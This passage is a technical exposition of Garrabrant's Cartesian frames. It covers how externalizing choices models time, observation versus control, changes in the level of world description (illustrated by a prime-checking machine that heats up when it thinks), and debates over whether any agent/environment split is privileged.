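The extra plans make sense if the externalized choice comes first. Garrabrant's example also uses a three-digit binary number, but now the digits are set in order. Yosef chooses the first, then Zoe chooses the second, then Yosef chooses the third, and each sees the earlier digits. Yosef has two ways to set the first digit and four ways to set the third (0, 1, the same as Zoe's digit, or the opposite), which gives eight options. Zoe can choose 0, choose 1, copy the first digit or negate it:

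| Yosef's first digit, then third | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe negates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then negate Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then negate Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

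Yosef sees Zoe's choice of the second digit before he makes his last choice, but the second digit is not observable in this frame. Observing it requires that he can condition all of his choices on it, and he can use it to choose the third digit but not the first. It follows from this definition that an observable set contains either all or none of the worlds in a column, but the column where Zoe copies Yosef's first digit contains worlds with either second digit, depending on his first choice.

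Externalizing the first digit splits Yosef's options into two parts of four, by first digit. A plan picks one option from each part, so there are 16 plans. The environment has eight options, one for each combination of a first digit and one of Zoe's four policies. Half of them are duplicates because, for example, when the first digit is fixed at 0, Zoe's policy of copying it gives the same result as always choosing 0. Four columns remain, one for each way to set the first two digits, and the 16 rows are all the ways to make the third digit depend on the first two. Since every combination of entries occurs in some row, the second digit is now observable.

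Yosef has more options after losing one of his choices, which seems odd. When he chose the first digit, his plan for the third digit could depend on it, but an option that began with 0 never used its instructions for a first digit of 1. Merging the plans that led to the same worlds reduced the total from 32 to eight. When the first digit belongs to the environment, Yosef's plan has to cover both cases, so all 16 plans for the third digit are different.

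To generalise this, Garrabrant represents a time by a partition $T$ of $W$, with two histories in the same part if they agree up to that time. He calls a partition $V$ observable in $C$ after time $T$ if it is observable in $\mathrm{External}^T(C)$. So the second digit is observable for Yosef after the first digit.

### Time as a sequence of externalizations

Later times give finer partitions, since histories that agree up to noon also agree up to eleven. A sequence of times gives a sequence of nested partitions $T_0, \dots, T_n$, from $T_0 = \{W\}$, when nothing has happened, to $T_n$, which separates all histories. Externalizing each partition in turn gives a sequence of frames, each a multiplicative subagent of the one before. Each frame represents the agent from that time onwards, with its past choices as part of its environment. Garrabrant thinks this is more natural than cutting an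 agent into momentary slices, though he notes that one can also recover the slices, because each agent in the sequence has a partner that combines with it to make up the previous agent.

For Yosef, the sequence looks like this:

| Externalized so far | Rows × columns, without duplicates | Controllable sets | Observable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 × 4 | 162 | 2 |
| First digit | 16 × 4 | 16 | 16 |
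| First two digits | 16 × 4 | 16 | 16 |
| All three digits | 1 × 8 | 0 | 256 |

Zoe's move changes nothing in the table, because Yosef makes no choice between the first digit and hers. The count of 162 comes from the same kind of subtraction as before. Yosef can ensure a set if, for at least one first digit, the set contains a world for each digit Zoe could pick. For each first digit, 7 of the 16 subsets of the four possible worlds fail this test, so he cannot ensure $7 \times 7 = 49$ sets. He also cannot prevent 49 sets, and four sets are in both groups, which leaves $256 - 49 - 49 + 4 = 162$. After the first digit, he controls only the $2^4 = 16$ sets that contain exactly one of the two worlds in each of the four columns.

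Garrabrant proves that this pattern always holds. As the partition gets finer, the agent never gains a controllable set and never loses an observable one. The claim about control follows from the definition of a multiplicative subagent. The later agent chooses $x$ from $X$, while the earlier agent chooses both $x$ and some $y$ from $Y$, where $y$ stands for the choices made in between. If the later agent has an $x$ that keeps the world in $S$ whatever $y$ is, the earlier agent can also ensure $S$ by choosing that $x$ with any $y$. The same argument applies to preventing $S$.

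The later agent can observe any $S$ that the earlier agent can observe. To show this, take any two plans of the later agent, $q_0$ and $q_1$. The later agent needs a plan for "if $S$, do $q_0$, and if not, do $q_1$". Its environment now includes the past choices, which fix a part $b$ of the earlier options. Because the earlier agent can observe $S$, it has, for each $b$, an option that does $q_0(b)$ in $S$ and $q_1(b)$ elsewhere. In every column, this option gives the same world as $q_0(b)$ or $q_1(b)$. Both of those agree with the past recorded in $b$, so the option also belongs to $b$. Choosing one such option for each $b$ gives the plan the later agent needs.

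Garrabrant describes time as a kind of ritual in which an agent gives up control over the world and gains the ability to condition on it. The theorem allows either the control or the ability to condition to stay the same, though, as at Zoe's move.

The theorem also applies to nested partitions unrelated to time. Suppose someone externalizes Yosef's third digit first. Two of his options always set that digit to 0, one for each first digit, so they fall in the same part. In the column where the environment picks that part and Zoe copies, his choice between them still decides Zoe's digit. Externalizing his first digit therefore makes her digit observable for Yosef, but externalizing only his third does not. So the table contains some evidence about the order of the moves, if someone has already divided the worlds by digit.

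The theory therefore recovers only part of what Garrabrant hoped for when he set out to derive time, since the partitions that represent times come from outside the frame. He was unsure that this was the best account, and as an alternative he suggested looking at pairs of partitions $U$ and $V$ such that some subagent can choose $U$ while observing $V$, and asking how much finer one partition can get before the other has to become coarser. He thought this trade-off looked a lot like time, and left it as an open direction.

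### Assuming an event and conditioning on it

Someone who sees rain can reason as if the sunny worlds did not exist, or can still consider them while deciding only what to do in the rain. Decision theorists call the first approach updateful and the second updateless. Garrabrant gives eight equivalent definitions of observation, and two groups of them correspond to these two approaches.

The updateful definition uses assuming. An agent can observe a finite partition $V = \{S_1, \dots, S_n\}$ if

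$$C \simeq \mathrm{Assume}^{S_1}(C) \mathbin{\&} \dots \mathbin{\&} \mathrm{Assume}^{S_n}(C).$$

This is the earlier division of the person at the window into one agent who is promised rain and another who is promised sun.

The updateless definition replaces the promise with a limit on the agent's influence. An agent is powerless outside $S$ if, whenever one of its options leads to a world outside $S$ in some column, all its options lead to that same world in that column. Then $V$ is observable if

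$$C \simeq C_1 \otimes \dots \otimes C_n, \qquad \text{where each } C_i \text{ is powerless outside } S_i.$$

The agents now form a team and act together. One can construct them by taking

$$C_i = \mathrm{Assume}^{S_i}(C) \mathbin{\&} 1_{T_i},$$

where $T_i$ contains the worlds of the frame that lie outside $S_i$, and $1_{T_i}$ is the frame of a bystander who is promised $T_i$. For the umbrella, the agent who decides what to do in the rain has the frame

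| | Rain | Sun, with umbrella | Sun, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in the rain | $ur$ | $us$ | $ns$ |
| No umbrella in the rain | $nr$ | $us$ | $ns$ |

Her partner, who decides what to do in the sun, has the same table with rain and sun swapped. Together they have four pairs of options, and only two columns fit both frames. In one column it rains and the rain decider's choice determines the world, and in the other it is sunny and the sun decider's choice determines it. This gives the familiar table with four rows and two columns.

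The two definitions agree about which partitions are observable, but they divide the agent differently. The rain decider in the updateless version is a multiplicative subagent of the whole person, while the agent who is promised rain is not a subagent of her of any kind. There is no morphism from that agent's frame to the whole person's, because the sun column in the whole person's frame would need a matching column in the other frame, which contains only rainy worlds.

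Garrabrant prefers the updateless version, although it is more complicated, because he expects it to handle approximate observations better. His general reason is that a subagent can have a very small effect on worlds where it does not make its observation. Suppose that on some sunny days a neighbour who knows the person well carries an umbrella exactly when she would have carried one in the rain, and that the worlds include this. Her rainy-day choice now makes a difference on some sunny days, so by the strict definition she cannot observe rain, even though she sees it clearly. The updateless description needs only a small change, because the rain decider still has no effect when it isn't raining, except on the days when the neighbour acts on her rainy-day choice. The updateful description gives her sunny-day self control over what the neighbour does, as if that self could change what she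 would have done in the rain.

A similar idea appears in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), which represents a situation as a finite set built from independent factors rather than as a table. There, an agent observes an event $E$ if its choice is independent of whether $E$ happens and, given that $E$ does not happen, is also independent of everything in the world that the agent cares about. An agent that observes $E$ in this sense can safely assume $E$, even though $E$ may be false. The second condition is close to being powerless outside $E$, but it depends on the chosen model of the world. If the person does not care what her neighbour carries and leaves it out of her model, the neighbour no longer prevents her from observing the rain.

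## Changing the level of description

As the neighbour's umbrella showed, what an agent can observe depends on $W$ as well as on where the boundary is drawn, but every operation on frames so far has kept $W$ fixed. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant says that one might have a model that specifies the universe down to its subatomic particles and still want to describe agents in everyday terms. This requires a way of turning a frame over one set of worlds into a frame over another.

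### Merging worlds

Let $p$ be a function from a detailed world set $W$ to a coarse one $V$, which sends each detailed world to the coarse world it belongs to. It turns any frame over $W$ into a frame over $V$:

$$p^\circ(A, E, \cdot) = (A, E, \star), \qquad a \star e = p(a \cdot e).$$

The agent and the environment keep all their options, and only the entries of the table change. Garrabrant and colleagues call $V$ a coarse version of $W$ if every world in $V$ comes from at least one world in $W$. They picture $W$ as a plane divided into neighbourhoods of worlds, each treated as a single new world. A proposition is true at the new world if it is true throughout the neighbourhood, but if it is true in only part of the neighbourhood, it is unsettled there.

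Their example is a person who wants a snack and can either ask for chocolate or not. The house may have only oranges, only apples, or one of these fruits together with chocolate. The worlds record what the person ends up with, an orange ($o$), an apple ($a$) or chocolate ($c$):

| | Oranges | Apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | $o$ | $a$ | $c$ | $c$ |
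| Don't ask | $o$ | $a$ | $o$ | $a$ |

No two columns are the same. Now suppose that the person enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3, and let $p$ send each snack to its level of enjoyment. The top row becomes 2, 2, 3, 3 and the bottom row becomes 2, 2, 2, 2. The columns now come in two pairs of duplicates, and deleting the duplicates leaves

| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
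|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

The four environments have become two, because which fruit is in the house makes no difference to anything the new worlds record.

### From coarse to fine

A single function is enough for merging because each detailed world belongs to exactly one neighbourhood. In the other direction there is a choice to make. Level 2 could become an apple or an orange, and nothing in the coarse table says which. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the choice to the environment. They use a frame over $W$ whose rows are the coarse worlds and whose columns are the possible ways of filling in the detail:

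| | Fruit means apple | Fruit means orange |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $a$ | $o$ |
| 3 | $c$ | $c$ |

Each environment of the refined frame is an environment of the coarse frame paired with one of these columns. The same construction turned a player's game inside a team into the player's own frame. In the snack example, pairing the two coarse environments with the two ways of filling in the fruit gives the four columns of the original table.

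The match is that good only because the environment chose the fruit in the original frame. If the agent had chosen the missing detail, refining would have assigned that choice to the environment. In the opposite order, refining a coarse frame and then merging the worlds again always gives back the coarse frame, up to duplicate columns, as long as the columns include every way of filling in the detail.

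### What survives merging

Morphisms remain morphisms when the description of the world becomes coarser, because two ways of looking up a cell that give the same detailed world also give the same coarse world. An agent that was at least as strong as another therefore remains so. Coarsening can also create new morphisms. The driver's second morphism, for example, existed only because all outcomes worth 5 counted as one world.

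Equivalent frames also stay equivalent, since duplicate rows remain duplicates when the description of the worlds changes. Frames that are not equivalent may become so. For example, the frame for a house that never stocks oranges has two columns instead of the four above, but the two frames become equivalent once the worlds record only enjoyment.

Sums, products and duals come out the same whether one merges the worlds before or after taking them, but the order matters for the tensor, which describes two agents acting as a team. In the party vote, the team of Jack and Kate had two columns when the worlds recorded everybody's vote, and it still has two if one then merges those worlds into "party" and "no party". Merging the worlds before forming the team gives the six columns found earlier, because the merged frames no longer record who voted for what.

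The change of description preserves control best. Take a set $T$ of coarse worlds, and let $S$ contain every detailed world that $p$ sends into $T$. A row of the detailed table lies inside $S$ exactly when the same row of the coarse table lies inside $T$. So the agent can ensure $S$ in the detailed frame if and only if it can ensure $T$ in the coarse one, and the same holds for preventing and controlling.

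An agent can still seem to lose control when someone coarsens the description. If the worlds record only whether the person gets wet, the person who chooses an umbrella without knowing the weather controls nothing, because she can ensure that she stays dry but not that she gets wet. She still controls whether she carries the umbrella, but the coarser description can't represent this, because the world "dry" covers cases both with and without an umbrella.

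Observation carries over in only one direction. If the agent can observe $S$ in the detailed frame, it can observe $T$ in the coarse one, because an option that copied another exactly still copies it after the merging.

### A machine that heats up when it thinks

The counterexample comes from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post in Garrabrant's series. Someone gives an AI a number and asks whether it is prime. The AI can work out the answer, which uses a lot of energy and makes the machine hot, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking and stay cool. Or it can waste the energy for no reason and give one of the two fixed answers anyway. Each world has three letters, for whether the number is prime ($P$ or $N$), whether the answer is accurate ($A$ or $I$), and whether the machine ends up hot or cool ($H$ or $C$):

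| | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Think, answer correctly | $PAH$ | $NAH$ |
| Think, answer incorrectly | $PIH$ | $NIH$ |
| Don't think, say "prime" | $PAC$ | $NIC$ |
| Don't think, say "not prime" | $PIC$ | $NAC$ |
| Waste energy, say "prime" | $PAH$ | $NIH$ |
| Waste energy, say "not prime" | $PIH$ | $NAH$ |

Let $p$ delete the third letter, so that the worlds describe only the question and the answer. The two rows that say "prime" become duplicates, as do the two that say "not prime", and four rows remain:

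| | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly | $PA$ | $NA$ |
| Answer incorrectly | $PI$ | $NI$ |
| Say "prime" | $PA$ | $NI$ |
| Say "not prime" | $PI$ | $NA$ |

This table has the same pattern as the one for the person looking out of the window, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime.

In the detailed table it cannot, because the test for observation covers every pair of options, including the two that leave the machine cool. The policy "if it is prime, say 'prime' without thinking, and if not, say 'not prime' without thinking" would need a row with $PAC$ and $NAC$, a machine that always answers correctly and never warms up, and the table has no such row. Full observation at this level would take sixteen rows, one for each pairing of the four worlds in the left column with the four in the right.

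The agent has the same six options in both tables and the environment has the same two, so the description has changed but the boundary has not. The AI also controls the same things, as far as both sets of worlds can express them. In both tables it can guarantee a correct answer, guarantee an incorrect one, or settle which word it says. So there is a description under which the AI can guarantee the right answer about a number it does not "observe", which is possible because the definition of observing is so demanding. By contrast, the person choosing her umbrella blind had no way to guarantee that it matched the weather.

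Garrabrant's explanation is that a conditional policy has to be indistinguishable from the fixed policies it copies, and whether it is depends on what one records. Something inside the machine differs when it works out that the number is prime and when it outputs "prime" without working it out, but the shorter worlds leave out this difference.

Refining the coarse table would not restore the original. Each of the two answers to each kind of number can be hot or cool, and the environment would now determine which. The machine would still observe primality, but it would no longer control its own temperature.

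### How much depends on leaving things out

The umbrella table has the same difficulty, which would appear if the worlds specified whether the person looked out of the window. She would then have six options that correspond to the machine's, with looking in place of heating up. She could no longer observe rain, because no row would have her carry the umbrella in the rain and leave it behind in the sun without looking.

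Any frame in which the agent has at least two options is a less detailed version of one in which every pair of an agent option and an environment option has its own world. Merging the pairs that led to the same world in the original frame gives that frame back. In the detailed frame, each world records exactly what the agent chose, so the agent cannot observe a set that covers some columns and misses others. To do so, it would need, for any two different options $a_0$ and $a_1$, an option that produces the same world as $a_0$ in the columns inside the set and the same world as $a_1$ in the columns outside it. That option would have to be both $a_0$ and $a_1$.

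Extra detail can also have the opposite effect, as it did with the weather forecast. So a finer description adds events that an agent might observe, but makes it harder to observe any event already in the coarser description.

This doesn't contradict Garrabrant's aims. His first post lists a notion of when two histories count as the same in some coarse model of the world as one of the theory's basic elements. But it means that a claim about observation, such as "The machine can observe whether the number is prime", is incomplete unless we specify what counts as the machine and how much detail the worlds include. Whether the machine can control the event depends only on the boundary, once both descriptions can express the event.

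### Observing later and observing coarsely

Yosef could observe Zoe's digit only once someone had externalized his own first digit, and the prime-number machine can observe primality only when the description leaves out heat. In a comment under the last post of his series, Garrabrant said these two kinds of partial observation seemed similar enough that it might be possible to unify them.

A reader argued in reply that they are different. The argument uses a function that "heats" every world by changing each $C$ to an $H$. This function discards the same information as deleting the letter, but its outputs are still worlds in the original $W$, so the frames are easier to compare. The heated frame contains only the four hot worlds. Externalizing part of the machine's choice changes who chooses what but never removes a world from the table, so every frame obtained this way still contains all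 eight worlds and cannot be equivalent to the heated frame.

The reader offered this only as "suggestive", and it does leave a gap, because it shows that externalizing cannot produce the same frame, but externalizing can still make primality observable. Suppose we externalize the question "does the machine heat up, and if not, what does it say?" The four hot options fall into one part, and each of the two cool options gets its own part. The machine, which in effect has already settled whether to think, has four plans left. These cover every way of answering when hot, so it can observe whether the number is prime.

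The two changes affect the machine's control differently, though, and here the reader's conclusion looks right. After externalizing, some columns contain a single cool world that the machine can do nothing about, so the machine, like the agent facing the meteor, controls nothing. If we ignore the heat instead, the machine keeps all its control over its answers.

### Savage's small worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues connect changes of description with a problem raised by Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. Savage distinguished a small world, whose states, acts and outcomes the agent knows, from a large world that is too detailed for the agent to handle and may involve concepts it lacks. People make decisions in small worlds, which raises the question of what guarantees that the best act in the small world would also be best in the larger one. The philosopher James Joyce approached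 this question by studying how one decision problem refines another. Garrabrant and colleagues expect frames to help with this because frames allow movement between levels of description.

In the machine example, the best act depends on whether the worlds include heat. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 10, heating up subtracts 3, and nine numbers in ten are not prime. If the worlds ignore heat, working out the answer is worth 10 and always saying "not prime" is worth 9. If they include heat, working out the answer is worth only 7, while always saying "not prime" without heating up is still worth 9. Including heat also splits the single act of saying "not prime" into two, worth 9 without heating up and 6 with it.

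This can't happen with the snack, because an apple and an orange are both worth 2. Each option therefore has the same expected value before and after the merging, whatever probabilities one gives the four environments. A small world can be trusted if the worlds it merges are equally good, but checking this requires knowing how good the detailed worlds are, and Savage's agent may be unable to describe them.

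Even without values or probabilities, the result about ensurable sets shows that an option that guarantees a correct answer in the coarse table also guarantees one in every more detailed table that reduces to it. This covers only missing distinctions between worlds. If the small world omits a whole environment, as the umbrella table did before anyone thought of the meteor, the guarantee may not hold in the large world.

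## The view that no split is privileged

What an agent can observe depends on where we draw the boundary and on how much detail the worlds contain. This may suggest that the boundary is only a convenience, and that no way of splitting the world into agent and environment is better than any other. Some of Garrabrant's remarks lean toward this view, and parts of the mathematics support it. Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using Cartesian frames.

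### Garrabrant's doubts about variables

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant calls a frame a way of "conceptually carving up the world". He was equally cautious about variables, such as whether it rains. He wanted to derive them from the worlds, and he allowed for several incompatible sets of them.

We can pick out one of the four umbrella worlds by asking whether the person carries an umbrella and whether it rains. We can also ask whether it rains and whether the umbrella matches the weather, or whether she carries an umbrella and whether it matches, because any two of the three answers fix the third. In each pair, the agent can determine the answer to either question while the environment determines the other, so the three pairs give six two-by-two frames in which each world appears once.

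Probabilities don't always determine which of these frames to use. Suppose it rains on a quarter of days, and she carries the umbrella on half of all days regardless of the weather. Rain is then independent of carrying, and also of matching, because the umbrella matches the weather half the time whether it rains or not. So we can take carrying and rain as the variables and matching as their joint result, or take rain and matching as the variables and carrying as their joint result. This symmetry depends on her carrying the umbrella exactly half the time. If she carried it on 60% of days, still regardless of the weather, it would match the weather on 60% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones, so rain and matching would no longer be independent.

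In the slides for a later talk, Garrabrant praises Pearl's method of inferring causes from statistics but calls it "cheating", because the phrase "given a collection of variables" hides a lot of the work. He argues that the method infers order in time from the statistics together with a given way of dividing the world into variables, not from the statistics alone.

His strongest statement in the 2020 post is in a footnote. He writes that problems like "agent simulates predictor" make him think we shouldn't treat the world as having a single "true" set of variables, though he doesn't try to justify this there. In that problem, a person faces Newcomb's two boxes but reasons better than the predictor and can work out what it will forecast. If she works out the forecast and takes both boxes whatever it is, the predictor only has to know this about her to leave the opaque box empty. So the forecast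 depends on a rough description of her computation, while the exact details of that computation depend on the forecast. But the two descriptions can't both be independent variables, because the details determine the rough description. That is some reason to want two sets of variables for one situation.

These remarks imply that there isn't exactly one correct split, but not that all splits are equally good. Garrabrant also didn't think that everything about agency depends on the description, since he hoped to find features that hold under every description.

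### Counting the splits

The number of possible splits grows quickly once we stop taking variables for granted. Suppose we want to split eight worlds between an agent with two options and an environment with four, so that each world appears exactly once. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to write eight worlds into a table with two rows and four columns. Reordering the rows or columns doesn't change the frame, and since all the cells differ, each frame turns up 2! × 4! = 48 times. The number of frames is therefore

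$$\frac{8!}{2! \cdot 4!} = 840.$$

Swapping agent and environment gives another 840. With the bystander and the agent that picks the world, the total is 1,682. If worlds may repeat, there are $8^8$ = 16,777,216 ways to fill in the two-by-four table alone.

The three people who each set one binary digit gave only eight splits, because each digit had to go wholly to one side. Here is a split that this rule leaves out:

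| | First two digits 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the sum even | 000 | 011 | 101 | 110 |
| Make the sum odd | 001 | 010 | 100 | 111 |

This agent controls whether the sum of the digits is even, which Mia, Noor and Otto could not do alone. The frame still makes sense, because Otto would have it if he saw the other two digits before setting his own and had ruled out every policy except making the sum even and making it odd. Any event that holds in exactly four of the eight worlds is controllable in 24 of the 840 splits, because the four worlds in the event form one row and there are 4! ways to line up the other four beneath them.

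The three digits are only one way to describe the eight worlds with three yes-or-no questions so that each combination of answers picks out one world. There are 840 such descriptions, the same as the number of splits. Each split looks natural under three of these descriptions, because the agent then settles one question and the environment settles the other two.

Renaming the worlds can turn any of the 840 splits into any other. So if $W$ is a bare set, whose members differ only in their names, nothing about $W$ can favour one of these splits over another. This is the best formal argument for the view that no split is privileged. It is sound for a bare set, but it doesn't apply if the worlds have further structure, such as when some of them resemble each other more than others do.

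Garrabrant addresses part of this in a later post, *Boundaries vs Frames*. In it, a boundary sorts objects into an inside and an outside, while a frame factors the possible states of the world into an inside and an outside that vary independently. Every boundary defines a frame, but some frames don't correspond to any boundary. For three people with eight possible joint states, there are eight boundaries and 1,682 frames. Anyone who wants to consider only boundaries has to choose the objects first, and Garrabrant argues that imagining the world as a collection of objects already means factoring its states.

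### Which side is the agent

Duality also raises doubt about which side of a split to call the agent. Every frame has a dual, which swaps agent and environment, so every definition that applies to agents also has a version for environments. Suppose a football player, his teammates and the opposition together determine the result of a match. Moving the teammates across the boundary turns the player's frame into the team's frame. In the dual frames, the same move turns an agent made up of the teammates and the opposition into the opposition alone. In general, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $C$ is a multiplicative subagent of $D$ exactly when $D^*$ is a multiplicative subagent of $C^*$. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine whether the player gained teammates or the other side lost them.

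This symmetry also holds for the definitions in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, which include time and probability, so it does not arise only because frames leave them out. An agent there is a function that takes a history ending in an observation and returns probabilities for the next action. The definition of an environment is the same with "action" and "observation" swapped.

Still, duality doesn't rule out a single correct boundary, because it exchanges the two sides without moving the line between them. The two sides of a frame can also differ in what they can observe. The person who looks out of the window can observe the weather, but in the dual frame the weather can't observe whether she carries an umbrella, because under each of her weather-dependent policies the weather determines whether she does. Defining the agent as the side that can observe the other would require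 at least one more condition, because the powerless bystander observes everything. That condition would have to come from some account of what an agent is.

### Four conditions for agency

Abel and colleagues, who work on reinforcement learning, start from such an account, which they adapt from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. A system has agency if it meets four conditions:

- It is an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings.
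- It is the source of its own actions.
- It has goals or norms that regulate how it deals with its environment.
- It adapts its behaviour in the light of those goals.

Abel and colleagues argue that applying any of these conditions requires first making one of the four arbitrary choices that make up a reference frame.

For individuality, the choice is where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. An example from Jiang is a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent could include the whole network and the random number generator, or only the network's last few layers.

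For the source of action, they compare a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird flapping its wings. The energy that topples the wall comes from the ball and its operator, while the bird's movement starts within the bird. Kenton and colleagues' causal method for finding agents comes close to drawing this distinction, and they state that its results are relative to the variables in the causal model. Abel and colleagues infer that in some cases, the method finds an agent with one plausible set of variables but not with another.

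The difficulty with goals is that every system behaves as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° may have the goal of doing so, and a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. Excluding such goals requires an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

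A system may follow a fixed rule that assigns an action to each situation. If any change in output counts as adapting, the system adapts whenever a new situation leads to a different action. If only a change in the rule counts, it never adapts.

Abel and colleagues' reference frame is meant to determine whether a system has agency, whereas a Cartesian frame calls one side the agent from the start, even if that side is the weather or a bystander with one option, and describes what it could do. Only the first of the four commitments, the boundary, corresponds to a split. Their examples of ways to formalise it are a cut through a graph and a Markov blanket (a set of variables that screens off a system's inside from its outside). Their choice of causal variables is closer to Garrabrant's worries about where variables come from. The commitments about goals and adaptation have no counterpart in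 a Cartesian frame, so the two arguments support each other mainly on boundaries and variables.

The argument about agency has gaps. The main claim is about any measurement of agency, but the supporting claim about causal variables is only that the choice of variables matters in some cases, and the claim about adaptation is only about "many" systems. Also, agency as a whole may not depend on the frame even if each separate condition does. If no sensible set of variables makes the wall the source of its own fall, then the wall lacks agency under every sensible reference frame, even if the answers about its goals and adaptation vary.

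### Work since 2025

Some later papers cite Abel and colleagues without disputing them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) lists their paper in a footnote with other recent work on AI agency. Other papers are relevant to individual premises of their argument.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, support the premise about goals. They examine a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour. The standard example is a mouse in a maze with cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one pursuing the black hole.

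MacDermott and colleagues had proved that nothing counts as goal-directed towards an outcome it can't affect. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, whether this rules out the black hole depends on how one models the mouse, since the mouse's choices could lead to different but equally valuable states. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. Their argument is strongest against this kind of definition, and they concede that if a model can't measure something, the model may be inadequate. So the difficulty of measuring goals doesn't show that there is no fact about them.

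In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a partial answer to the problem of trivial goals. They accept that any variable counts as an agent if its utility is constant, but point out that this description makes no substantive predictions. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its rule for choosing differs between at least two settings of the rest of the system. A thermostat stuck at 20° fails this test. A working thermostat also fails if its rule stays the same in every situation the model covers, but it can pass if the model includes, say, an engineer who reprograms it when someone changes the heater. The test rules out the most trivial goals, but its result still depends on what the modeller includes.

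Jørgensen and colleagues also give an example of agency at two levels. In an actor-critic system, a common reinforcement learning design, the critic tries to predict rewards accurately and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part maximises the actual reward, yet the whole system seems to. They show when a model with one reward-maximising agent is a valid abstraction of the model with two agents. Both models can be right at once, which counts against there being only one correct description. But they have to fit together in a way one can check, so not every description is acceptable.

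*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) contains an objection to leaving the boundary to observers. If an external agent is needed to separate a system from its surroundings, then another agent is needed to separate that one from its surroundings, and so on without end. This is a problem for the view that a system becomes an individual only when an observer draws a line around it. It is less of a problem for a claim that holds relative to a frame, because the claim can be true without anyone choosing the frame. For example, a passenger sitting in a moving train is at rest relative to the train whether or not anyone measures it.

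### Does it follow that no split is privileged?

The number of possible splits doesn't show whether any of them is privileged. On a smooth, motionless ball, any point can serve as the north pole, and turning the ball takes any grid of latitude and longitude to any other, just as renaming worlds takes any of the 840 splits to any other. The Earth has just as many possible grids, but because it spins, two of its points are special and most grids don't fit its rotation. Among those that do, the choice of zero longitude is still a convention.

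Some facts, such as the distance between Paris and Rome, are the same on every grid. Likewise, the theorem that nothing is both controllable and observable holds for all 1,682 frames. It shows that some facts about agency don't depend on the choice of split, but it gives no reason to prefer one split to another.

Many apparent rivals aren't in competition, either. The frame for Mia and the frame for Mia and Noor as a team describe two different agents, and both can be correct. Abel and colleagues grant that drawing a boundary may be unlike the other conditions, since it selects which system one is talking about, but reply that their argument about agency doesn't rest on the boundary alone. That reply doesn't help with the question of splits, where the boundary matters most. It is harder to settle cases in which people disagree about the limits of one agent, such as whether a robot's motors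 belong to it. Even there, Abel and colleagues imply that some boundaries are implausible when they say that an agent has many "plausible" ones. If that distinction reflects more than habit, some splits are better than others, even if no single one is best.

John Wentworth accepts in his post *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* that whether something is an agent depends on who is modelling it, but he says this leaves a puzzle, because people largely agree that humans are agents and rocks are not. He compares this agreement to the crab-like animals that evolved in several separate lineages, whose similarity needs an explanation other than common descent. A commenter on the post doubts that agency is subjective at all, since people once disagreed about whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid, and it turned out to be something definite. The heat example shows that disagreement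 is weak evidence for subjectivity, but agreement isn't conclusive evidence against it. People may agree because certain boundaries mark real regularities, in which case some splits are privileged. They may also agree because they have similar brains and needs, in which case their agreement would reflect those similarities more than where agents end.

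## The view that the world's structure favours some splits

Renaming the worlds can turn any of the 840 two-by-four splits of eight worlds into any other, so a bare set of worlds gives no reason to prefer one of them. People who think agents have real boundaries usually assume the world has more structure than a bare set. They think that some worlds are likelier than others, that some events cause others, or that the world consists of things. Several researchers, including Garrabrant, have proposed adding structure of this kind. Each proposal makes some splits stand out, but also raises the question of whether the added structure was itself somebody's choice.

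### Tables made of rectangles

The smallest proposal appears in a comment under *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post in Garrabrant's series. It adds nothing to the worlds and only restricts which frames to study. Garrabrant suggests looking at frames in which

$$a_0 \cdot e_0 = a_1 \cdot e_1 \quad \Rightarrow \quad a_0 \cdot e_0 = a_0 \cdot e_1.$$

If two cells hold the same world, the cells where each one's row crosses the other's column must hold it too. So the cells that hold any one world form a rectangle, meaning a set of rows crossed with a set of columns, though the rows or columns need not be adjacent. The table divides into these rectangles, one for each world that occurs in it.

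Here is a table that passes and one that fails:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ur & us & m \\ nr & ns & m \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} \text{dry} & \text{dry} \\ \text{wet} & \text{dry} \end{pmatrix}$$

The first example is the umbrella table with the meteor. The world $m$ fills one column and every other world has a single cell, so the cells of each world form a rectangle. In the second example, the rows are umbrella and no umbrella, the columns are rain and sun, and the worlds record only whether the person gets wet. "Dry" appears at the top left and the bottom right, so the condition requires it at the bottom left as well. The condition fails because the person is wet there.

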